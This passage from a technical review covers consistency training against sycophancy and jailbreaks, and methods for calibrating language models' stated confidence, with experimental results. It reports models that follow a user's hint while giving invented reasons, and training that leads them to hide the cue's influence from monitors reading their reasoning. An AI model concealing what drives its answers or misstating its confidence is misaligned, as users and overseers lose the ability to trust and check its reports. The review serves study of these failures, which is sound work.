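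ACT doesn't use the model's answers, so the developer doesn't need to sample any targets. But it requires access to the model's activations. BCT needs only ordinary fine-tuning.

### Results on five models

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking mode off, and compared the methods with two alternatives. The first was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another without a separate reward model. They used the model's answer to the clean prompt as the better one and its answer to the wrapped prompt as the worse one. The second was fine-tuning on stale targets, which an older model had written.

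The sycophancy test used MMLU, a set of four-option questions on many subjects. The first figure in each cell is how often the model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested, and the second is its accuracy when the user suggested nothing, both in per cent.

| Model | Untrained | Stale targets | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
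| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

ACT and BCT did about equally well, and neither reduced accuracy much. DPO was the best method for the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic.

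The models were still quite sycophantic after BCT. Before BCT, Gemma 3 27B got 18.6% of the plain questions wrong. If the user's suggestion were a random choice among the three wrong options, a model that ignored the suggestion would still pick that option about 6% of the time, and so avoid it 94% of the time. Gemma avoided it 68% of the time before BCT and 80% after. By the same estimate, BCT removed between a third and just under half of the user's influence in each of the five models, much less than it removed in GPT-3.5.

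For jailbreaks, they trained only on requests that the model refused when stated plainly but answered when disguised, which gave 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The first figure below is the percentage of attacks that succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests. The second is the percentage of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks that the model answered.

| Model | Untrained | Stale targets | DPO | ACT | BCT |
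|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 / 95.2 | – | 2.2 / 88.6 | 16.9 / 93.3 | 2.1 / 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 93.3 | – | 1.8 / 88.5 | 13.5 / 95.2 | 3.5 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 98.1 | 3.9 / 81.9 | 20.8 / 91.4 | 72.4 / 100 | 33.7 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 97.1 | 6.1 / 69.9 | 5.6 / 76.2 | 56.3 / 100 | 11.0 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 98.1 | 11.2 / 87.5 | 3.5 / 63.8 | 52.2 / 95.2 | 2.9 / 73.1 |

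BCT stopped far more attacks than ACT, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of these harmless requests. The training data contained no harmless requests, which developers normally include to prevent this. The second figures are rough because they come from only 105 requests. ACT hardly affected harmless requests, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded against Gemini and the Gemma 3 models.

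The harm from stale targets seems to depend on which model wrote them. For sycophancy, GPT-3.5 wrote them, and training on them cut Gemini's accuracy on plain questions from 90% to 66%, probably because Gemini learned GPT-3.5's mistakes. For jailbreaks, the targets came from the previous generation of the same family, which was much closer in ability. Gemini then handled harmless requests better than it did after BCT, and general knowledge was only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower across the three models tested. Answers from a slightly older model may therefore do little harm, but their quality limits what the new model can learn.

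### On-policy training and other parts of the network

BCT is off-policy, so Han and colleagues compared it with an on-policy version, in which the student sees the wrapped prompt and a frozen teacher sees the clean one. Averaged over three models, 15.4% of answers followed the user's wrong suggestion before training, compared with 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. In one case, BCT lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 28 points, a loss that on-policy training largely avoided.

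They also trained a separate model to find new jailbreaks for each defended model. On-policy training stopped about 99% of these attacks. The paper reports 87% for BCT, but describes this in one place as the share of attacks stopped and in another as the share that succeeded, so the size of on-policy training's advantage is unclear.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared four places in the network where training can impose consistency. Two of them were new. Attention weights control how much the model draws on each earlier token, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the part of each layer that then processes every token separately. The results are averages over five models:

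| What has to match | Cue's influence left on new multiple-choice prompts, % | Agreement with users' views in a separate test, % | Successful attacks (ClearHarm), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 100 | 90 | 35 |
| Output text (BCT) | 78 | 78 | 36 |
| Residual stream (ACT) | 4 | 80 | – |
| MLP activations | 19 | 84 | 37 |
| Attention weights | 2 | 84 | 27 |

The dash marks an inconsistency in the paper, which lists a figure for ACT but also states that the team did not test ACT on jailbreaks.

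Matching attention weights or the residual stream almost eliminated the cue's influence on multiple-choice questions. But the same models agreed with users at least 80% of the time in the separate test, where a model with no sycophancy would agree 50% of the time, so their resistance seems specific to the kind of prompt used in training.

BCT did much worse in Gautam and colleagues' experiments than in Irpan and colleagues'. Gautam and colleagues used LoRA, while Irpan and colleagues adjusted the model's own weights directly, so the ranking of the methods may depend on such details. The methods seem to change the model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues found that BCT made the activations for the two prompts less alike, while ACT hardly lowered the loss that BCT minimises.

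Training against one kind of pressure can also weaken resistance to another. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm and engaged when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. The jailbreak success rate then rose from 49% to 87%, probably because the model had learned to keep trying to help when it should have refused.

### When the model stops mentioning the cue

Many reasoning models sometimes follow a hint without telling the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models, describes models that work out the correct answer, switch to the hinted one, and give the user invented reasons for it. The switch is still visible in the written reasoning, so a person or program monitoring that reasoning can catch it.

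BCT can remove this evidence. The model wrote its target answer without seeing the cue, so the target never mentions it. Training therefore makes the model less likely to pick C, but also less likely to write "the user says the answer is C". If the second effect is stronger, the model will sometimes still follow the cue while giving reasons that hide its influence. On the inflation question, a BCT-trained Qwen3-8B argued that households must save more to keep up with rising prices, and picked C without mentioning the cue. One answer can't show that the training caused the omission, but *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested for this directly.

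Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often the model shows a chosen behaviour, such as picking the option that the cue suggests. The model writes many answers to both prompts. Let $p$ be the share of answers to the wrapped prompt that show the behaviour, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share for the clean prompt. Each answer to the wrapped prompt earns the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

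where $T$ is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. In the inflation example, $p$ is 0.40 and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.05. An answer that picks C earns $-0.35 \times 0.60 = -0.21$, and any other answer earns $+0.14$. An answer that mentions the user's claim and rejects it earns as much as one that never mentions it. If $p$ fell below 5%, the signs would reverse, so the reward doesn't teach the model to avoid C just because the user suggested it.

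Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on prompts that contained an argument for a wrong option. They tested the models on harder questions with six kinds of cue, including the trained one. BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue more than rate matching did. On the five other cues, the two methods helped Llama equally, but only rate matching helped GPT-OSS.

To measure concealment, they counted how often the response mentioned the cue when adding it had switched the model to the suggested answer. BCT substantially lowered the rate of mentions in both models, for the trained cue and on average for the others. Fine-tuning on clean prompts alone did not, so the consistency training was responsible. Rate matching lowered the rate for GPT-OSS on the trained cue but caused no significant drop on any untrained cue. If nearly all answers that mention a cue also follow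 it, penalising following the cue also penalises mentioning it, even though the reward does not depend directly on mentions.

Rate matching needed 64 questions, while BCT needed about 2,000. But it sampled 128 answers to each of the two prompts for every question, 16,384 in all. The models were right on fewer than a quarter of the test questions, so some of the apparent switches were probably due to chance. The researchers also counted indirect references to the cue as mentions, and a monitor might miss those.

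Rate matching could also handle cues that have no clean version. For example, the target could be the average rate over both orders of two options. Imran and colleagues propose such targets but did not test them.

### When the cue should matter

All these methods assume that the cue should not change the answer. (They also assume that the clean answer is good, and *Position* (2026) cites evidence that consistency training can amplify sycophancy that is already there.)

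Suppose a user asks for the dose of a drug and quotes a new label that halves it. If the developer treats the quotation as a cue and removes it from the clean prompt, the target answer will be the old dose. BCT would then train the model to ignore the label.

The right response to a source's claim depends on how reliable the source is. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 70%, B 20%, and C and D 5% each, and a source says the answer is B. If the source is right 25% of the time, it does no better than guessing, and the model should not change its answer. If it is right 90% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other options, Bayes' rule raises the probability of B to 87%.

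Chua and colleagues' suggestions are random, so ignoring them is correct. Irpan and colleagues describe training prompts in which the user always prefers a wrong answer, which could teach a model to distrust users even when they are right.

There is some evidence that training models to resist users' suggestions also makes them resist correct ones. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), Tang and Khanna trained two reasoning models on targets equivalent to BCT's. Afterwards, the models agreed less often with users who suggested the correct answer. Other training against sycophancy can have the same effect. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted only 27% to 47% of users' valid corrections.

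The two behaviours may be hard to separate because they partly rely on the same weights. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) set to zero 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers in each of two small models. The models became less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools. Larger models show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a more credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, while the rates for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%.

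A low rate of sycophancy is therefore not enough to show that training worked. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, borrow a better measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of valid corrections the model accepts, $F$ is the share of false corrections it accepts, and $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A model that accepts 80% of valid corrections and 40% of false ones has a $d'$ of about 1.1. If training lowers these rates to 50% and 14%, $d'$ is still about 1.1. Sycophancy has fallen by almost two thirds, but only because the model accepts fewer corrections of both kinds, and it is no better at telling valid ones from false ones.

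Basta and colleagues also tried instructing seven models to change an answer only on evidence they could check. The instruction mostly changed how readily the models gave way, and improved $d'$ in only one. Developers who use consistency training can at least keep real evidence in both prompts, remove only the opinion from the clean one, and measure $H$ as well as $F$ afterwards.

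## Teaching calibrated confidence without labelled answers

A model that keeps its answer under pressure can still misstate how likely that answer is to be right. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions and had it state its confidence in each answer. It reported near-maximum confidence 98% of the time but answered 57% of the questions correctly.

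A developer with an answer key could correct a model's stated confidence to match how often it is right. Several teams have tried to do this without a key, using signals from the model itself, such as how often it gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

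$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 60 of them and gets 45 right (75%). It states 60% confidence in the other 40 and gets 22 right (55%). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$.

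A low ECE does not mean that the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This ability is called discrimination, and its usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

If the model in the example stated 75% instead of 90% and 55% instead of 60%, its ECE would fall to zero, but its AUROC would stay at 0.61. If it stated 67% for every answer, its ECE would also be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and a user could not tell which answers to check. Conversely, a model that states 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one has a perfect AUROC but, at 67% accuracy, an ECE of about 0.32.

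### Three sources for a confidence target

| Source | Confidence in one answer | Needs labelled answers? |
|---|---|---|
| The pretrained base model | The probability that the base model gives to the answer | No |
| Self-consistency | The share of the model's other attempts that give the same answer | No |
| A hidden-state probe | The output of a small classifier that reads the model's activations | Yes, to train the classifier |

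A developer can attach this number to the answer without changing the model, or train the model to state the number itself. Only the second approach is self-distillation, but both depend on how good the target is.

### The model before post-training

Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant, tends to make it overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) attributes this to the training objective. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, so an answer that follows a prompt 70% of the time should get a probability of 70%. Reinforcement learning keeps raising the probability of whatever earns more reward, so the model can become nearly certain of an answer that earns only slightly more than the alternatives.

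Their experiment supports this explanation. Qwen3-4B had an average ECE of 0.163 across seven tasks. Fine-tuning lowered it to 0.034, while more reinforcement learning on the same data lowered it only to 0.135. Both methods used labelled answers, even though the model wrote some of the training text itself. However, matching the frequencies in text gives a calibrated model only if the text is right.

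Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model to correct its post-trained version's confidence on multiple-choice questions. They divide the post-trained model's logits by a number called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even without changing which option is most likely. Developers normally use labelled questions to choose the temperature, but they can also choose the one that brings the probabilities closest to the base model's.

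This goes wrong when the two models give different options the highest probability. Suppose there are two options, the post-trained model picks A, and the base model gives A only 40%. No temperature can bring the post-trained model's probability for A below 50%, so the best match is an infinite temperature, which makes both options equally likely. Enough such questions push the temperature too high and leave the post-trained model underconfident, even though it may have picked A because post-training made it more accurate.

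Their method, DACA, therefore fits the temperature only on questions where the models agree. It lowered the ECE of Gemma 3 12B on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than the 0.098 they got with labelled questions.

Leaving out every disagreement discards a lot of data. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the typical pair of models disagreed on 29% of questions in a medical test and 47% in a mathematics test. It gives each disagreement a weight instead. If the base model gives its favourite option 50% and the post-trained model's choice 40%, its support for that choice is 40/50, or 0.8. This is multiplied by the average support from other pretrained models of similar size. Average ECE fell from 0.067 with DACA to 0.051 on the medical test, and from 0.078 to 0.057 on the mathematics test. The extra models make the method less self-contained, although it still needs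 no labels.

Free-form answers, unlike multiple-choice ones, have no fixed set of options to compare. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) handles them by having the post-trained model write the answer and the base model score it. The confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. To avoid running a second model each time, *BaseCal* also trains a linear map that estimates the base model's final activations from the post-trained model's.

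Compared with the best alternative that used no labels, scoring with the base model cut ECE by 43% on average, and the linear map cut it by 35%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much error can remain:

| Test | Model's own probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| MMLU | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| WebQuestions | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
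| Natural Questions | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| SQuAD | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

On the first two tests, using the base model worked almost as well as using labels. On the other three, it roughly halved the error but still left the model badly calibrated.

DACA, SupportCal and BaseCal change only the confidence reported with an answer. The model still writes the same text, including any overconfident claims.

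### Why base models did badly in another study

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tried base-model confidence on five Qwen3 reasoning models and got much worse results. They compared it with self-consistency over 100 samples, averaging across five tests:

| Model | Error, base model | Error, self-consistency | AUROC, base model | AUROC, self-consistency |
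|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.221 | 0.081 | 0.390 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.273 | 0.130 | 0.344 | 0.828 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.325 | 0.140 | 0.410 | 0.819 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.280 | 0.124 | 0.366 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.291 | 0.120 | 0.434 | 0.820 |

The AUROC is below 0.5 for every model, so the base model tended to give higher scores to wrong answers than to right ones.

The most likely reason is response length. Tan and colleagues scored short answers, whereas these models reasoned first, typically for 500 to 1,700 tokens on the factual questions. In a 1,000-token response, a five-token answer can change the average probability by at most 0.005. The rest of the score measures how predictable the reasoning is. Hesitant, repetitive reasoning about a hard question may even be easier to predict, which would help explain the reversed ranking.

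Zollo and colleagues also tried leaving out the reasoning, but this increased the error. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error reached 0.81. The models got 91% of these problems right, so the error could be that large only if the base model gave their answers very low probabilities, around 10%. That is plausible for a model that has to predict the result of a calculation without seeing the working.

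The two studies also use different baselines and error measures. Tan and colleagues did not compare their method with plain self-consistency, so base-model confidence could beat every alternative they tested and still do worse than self-consistency with 100 samples. The Qwen3 table reports a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight, so its figures are not directly comparable with BaseCal's. The choice of error measure cannot explain the poor AUROC, though, because AUROC does not use bins.

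The WebQuestions results show why both measures matter. The base model had a lower calibration error than self-consistency (0.136 against 0.204) but a far worse AUROC (0.429 against 0.718). Its scores on GSM8K imply an average confidence of about 50%. If its average confidence was similar on WebQuestions, where the models got 38% of questions right, its calibration error would be fairly small simply because 50% is near the accuracy.

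Base-model confidence therefore looks useful for short answers, and unsafe to assume for models that reason at length.

### Agreement between samples

Self-consistency gave better results for reasoning models, but it takes a lot of compute to sample 100 answers to every question. In Zollo and colleagues' own method, BASC, the model answers each unlabelled question only twice, and the developer records whether the answers match. A single match is weak evidence, so the method pools results across many questions. For example, if 100 first answers have a token-probability score near 0.9 and 70 of the second answers match them, the method assigns 70% confidence to that score. Once deployed, the model has to answer each question only once.

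Across 36 combinations of model and test, this lowered the average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069. The AUROC stayed at about 0.65 because the method only rescales an existing score. A version that learned to predict agreement from the model's activations had a slightly higher ECE, about 0.08, but raised the AUROC to as much as 0.71. Sampling 100 answers gave an AUROC of 0.84, so the versions that need less compute lose much of the information about which answers to trust. None of these versions changes the model.

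### An attempt to make the model state its own consistency

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state confidence that reflected its self-consistency, and preregistered the plan, including a rule for when to stop. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The training target paired its most common answer with a confidence based on how many of the ten were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

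Training used only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions. Nearly all their confidence targets were high, so the model could fit the data by always stating 95% confidence. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. These results met the registered rule for stopping.

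Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets reached only 0.501, so the gain did not come from learning the format. Accuracy was still only 49.7%, but it had fallen just as far when every training answer was right, so the wrong answers in the training data probably did not cause the drop.

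The repaired model almost always states a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers where it stated 5% and 77% of those where it stated 95%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. That is probably less than half the original error, but the model is still overconfident when it states 95%.

This is less a test of self-consistency than the title suggests. The targets count correct answers, not matching ones, so computing them required an answer key. For the same reason, the AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli reports for the ten samples is not a fair estimate of what agreement alone can achieve. The repair was also an unplanned experiment with one model and one random seed. Its most useful lesson is that a model cannot learn when to express doubt if the developer has filtered out the doubtful cases.

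### Reading confidence from activations

A probe can sometimes find information in a model's activations that its stated confidence does not convey. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, use the simplest kind:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations just before the model writes its answer, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. The probe was trained on the model's attempts at 10,000 TriviaQA questions, each marked right or wrong, so the method needs labels. On new TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178, compared with 0.015 for the probe. On EntityQuestions, which the probe had not seen in training, the figures were 0.529 and 0.014.

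They then trained the model to state the probe's number. In one response, the model wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and gave its confidence as 85%. The probe gave 66%, so they replaced 85 with 66 throughout the response. Another model discarded responses whose wording didn't fit the new number, such as "definitely" next to 35%. Finally, they fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the edited responses.

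The same procedure works with other targets, which gives a direct comparison:

| Target for stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, three other tests | AUROC, three other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| How often the model gives the same answer | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| How often the model is right on the question | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe, for each response | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
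| Probe, averaged over the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The agreement target, which uses no labels, more than halved the error, so a model can learn to state its own consistency. The probe reduced the error further, and the benefit carried over to the other tests even though all its labels came from TriviaQA. By contrast, using labels to rescale the original model's stated confidence gave an ECE of 0.013 on TriviaQA but 0.274 elsewhere.

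The probe was a better target than the model's measured accuracy on each question, even though measured accuracy is closer to the truth. To test whether this was due to the probe's ranking of the training responses or to its values, Xi and colleagues combined each target's ranking with the other's values. The probe's ranking with the measured accuracy values lowered the error on the other tests to 0.145, while the opposite combination left it at 0.233. They suggest that the model can learn the probe's ranking because it comes from the model's own activations, whereas some of the variation in measured accuracy isn't reflected in those activations, so the model can only memorise it.

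The probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer correctly. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.65, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest was about as accurate as taking a majority vote.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia. Its self-consistency is 100% and its accuracy is zero. More samples would not reveal the mistake, and training on agreement would teach the model to state it with complete confidence. (Training on the majority answer itself would go further and reinforce the mistake.)

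Zollo and colleagues give an inequality that separates the two sources of error. Let $C$ be the reported confidence, $S$ the probability that another sample agrees, and $Z$ equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\big| \;\le\; \big|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\big| + \big|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\big|$$

Suppose a model gives the same answer every time it is asked each of 100 questions, and 80 of those answers are right while 20 are wrong, as in the Sydney example. A method that learns agreement perfectly assigns 100% confidence to all of them. The first term on the right is zero, but the second is 0.2, so the model is still overconfident by 20 percentage points on average. More unlabelled questions can reduce only the first term.

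The size of the second term depends on the task. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) measured the self-consistency of Qwen2.5-7B over 20 samples. On TriviaQA, self-consistency had an ECE of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.90. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the ECE was 0.28 and the AUROC was 0.55, so agreement between samples hardly indicated whether an answer was right.

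A probe does not solve this problem either. Xi and colleagues tested one on multiple-choice questions where a model chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options. The probe's average confidence on these questions was 67%, and the other confidence sources they tested ranged from 65% to 89%.

### What a thousand labels add

Ni and colleagues combine agreement with a small number of labels in a method called EliCal. They keep the model's weights fixed and train a small added module, which reads the question and predicts, before the model answers, how likely it is to be right. The module learns in two stages:

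1. It learns to predict self-consistency on about 560,000 questions without using their answers.
2. It continues training on 1,000 labelled questions, where the target is the share of the model's 20 samples that are correct.

The added module changes the reported confidence and leaves the original model available to write the answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with averages over five datasets used in training and five others:

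| Training | AUROC, same datasets | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, same datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0.712 | 0.697 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 labels only | 0.734 | 0.773 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Agreement, then 1,000 labels | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Agreement, then 560,000 labels | 0.865 | 0.858 | – | – |

Neither agreement nor 1,000 labels worked well alone, but together they came close to the result with all the labels. Ni and colleagues report that the combination reached about 98% of the best score. A fairer figure is about 94% of the possible improvement over chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5, on the training datasets. The gain was smaller for Llama 3 8B, whose AUROC on those datasets rose from 0.720 with agreement alone to 0.795 with the 1,000 labels added, compared with 0.833 with all the labels.

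The first stage also takes much less compute with two samples per question instead of 20, and the final AUROC was still 0.844. This fits Zollo and colleagues' finding that pairs of answers are enough when there are many questions.

The figure of 1,000 labels excludes those used to choose checkpoints. For every trained version, Ni and colleagues chose the checkpoint using labelled test questions from the training datasets, about 38,000 in all. This may inflate the scores on those datasets. The scores on the other datasets are better evidence because those datasets weren't used to choose checkpoints.

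The labels helped most where agreement had predicted correctness poorly. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the AUROC rose from 0.54 after the first stage to 0.82 after the second, and the ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05. A thousand labels can evidently teach the module that agreement is unreliable for a whole type of question. They are much less likely to correct its confidence that Sydney is Australia's capital, unless the sample includes enough similar mistakes about capitals.

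## Why copying a better-informed teacher causes overconfidence

Self-distillation can unintentionally change how confident a model sounds. When the teacher has seen the solution, it has good reason to be sure of it. A student trained to match that teacher can learn to sound just as sure without having seen the solution.

Suppose a student model has to pick which of four ingredients makes a certain chemical, and gets this kind of question right 30% of the time. The teacher's prompt includes a worked solution, so the teacher is nearly always right, reasons without hesitation and ends with "Confidence: 1.0". Training pushes the student towards the teacher at every token, including the stated confidence. The student may learn some chemistry this way, but it still has to answer the next question without a solution. If it reports 1.0 there too, a user cannot tell when it is guessing.

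### The argument in three steps

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, make this argument mathematically. Let $R$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The student's chance of success on question $x$, and the teacher's chance when it also sees context $z$, are

$$\mu(x) = P(R=1 \mid x), \qquad \mu_T(x,z) = P(R=1 \mid x, z)$$

A calibrated student would give $\mu(x)$, but the trained student might not. To see why, suppose a question has two possible answers, A (right) and B (wrong), and the model picks each half the time when it has no added context. Half of the contexts contain a sound solution, and with one of these the model picks A 90% of the time. The other half contain a misleading solution, which lowers that to 10%.

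1. The student cannot compute the teacher's chance of success from the question. That chance is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on a text the student never sees. The student's best guess is the average, 0.5, which is also its own success rate. The squared error that remains is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T \mid x)]$, or 0.16 here, and more training cannot remove it.
2. The teacher's answers vary less. Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, is 0.69 nats for an even split and 0.33 for a split of 90 to 10. A student that matches the teacher therefore becomes more decided than its own knowledge justifies.
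3. Developers choose contexts because they help. They leave out the misleading solutions, so the teacher's chance of success is always 0.9, while the student's is still 0.5. In general, $\mathbb{E}[\mu_T - \mu] > 0$. A student that learned this target perfectly would be overconfident by 40 percentage points.

The third step matters most, because with both kinds of context the student's best guess would have been calibrated.

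The argument also assumes that the teacher reports confidence in the solution it has seen. In on-policy training, though, the teacher scores the student's answer, and it could use the solution to notice that the answer is wrong and favour a low confidence number. If it always did so, its average confidence would match the student's success rate. But the teacher may instead repeat the "Confidence: 1.0" that ended the demonstrations in the researchers' SDFT prompts.

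Overconfidence should be less of a problem in consistency training, where the teacher sees less than the student and isn't given a solution that would make it confident. It could arise in refusal training, where the teacher's instruction often depends on whether the dataset labels a request as harmful, but the student has to judge the request without that label.

### What happened to stated confidence

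Zhang and colleagues trained two models with SDFT, whose teacher saw a demonstration, and with SDPO, whose teacher saw a successful attempt. The tasks were answering chemistry questions and choosing the right call to a software tool. Each cell gives mean stated confidence, accuracy and the gap between them, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Untrained | SDFT | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 89.7 / 31.0 / 58.7 | 97.2 / 49.1 / 48.1 | 93.5 / 80.6 / 12.9 |
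| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1 / 64.7 / 32.4 | 99.6 / 67.6 / 32.0 | 97.3 / 66.2 / 31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 83.1 / 33.8 / 49.3 | 88.2 / 45.2 / 43.0 | 94.9 / 63.0 / 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 91.1 / 54.4 / 36.7 | 98.1 / 67.6 / 30.5 | 98.5 / 68.0 / 30.5 |

Stated confidence rose in all eight cases, as the argument implies. But accuracy rose more, so the gap between the two shrank every time. Zhang and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their conclusion that distillation makes overconfidence worse and widens the gap. The untrained models were already badly overconfident, and distillation made them better at the task without teaching them to indicate where they still fail.

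The gap did widen for SDFT models on the task they had not trained on, by 8.1 points for Olmo on chemistry and by less than a point in the other three cases. Distillation therefore seems most likely to worsen overconfidence when the model picks up the teacher's tone but gains little skill.

SDFT can also make a model's stated confidence less informative. On the tool task, Qwen's score on a version of the AUROC that gives no credit for ties fell from 40% to 8.5%, because the model stated maximum confidence in nearly every answer. But on chemistry the score rose from 31% to 39%. SDPO improved the score in all four cases.

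In *Prospective Hindsight*, the same group (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) later asked the model during training to predict whether each of its answers would succeed. Of the science answers it predicted would succeed, the share that failed fell from 75.3% to 34.2% under plain SDPO. A model that always predicted success would show a similar fall as its answers improved, so this is only weak evidence of better self-knowledge.

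One method gives double weight in the loss to answers whose outcome the model predicted wrongly. The final failure share was 23.9%, compared with 33.3% when randomly chosen answers got the extra weight. On tool use the difference was smaller (33.6% against 36.3%), and triple weight did worse than random choice.

Making a model larger does not by itself prevent overconfidence. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, SDFT brought stated confidence close to 100% in Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The paper also describes a "scaling law of miscalibration" that it says covers leading commercial models. But in its chemistry test of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6's average stated confidence matched its accuracy, at 83.8%, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident.

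### Replacing the teacher's confidence

Their repair, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), keeps the teacher's reasoning as the target but replaces its confidence:

1. The student answers a question eight times without the context, and a verifier marks each answer. If three are right, the student's measured success rate is 0.375.
2. The student writes another answer. The developer replaces the confidence at the end with 0.375, and does the same to the confidence in the teacher's context.
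3. Training reduces the reverse KL divergence as usual.

The confidence comes after the reasoning, so the student can still learn how to solve the problem from the better-informed teacher. SDPO already samples several answers per question, so CaOPD adds little computation there. SDFT normally samples one, so adding CaOPD requires eight more.

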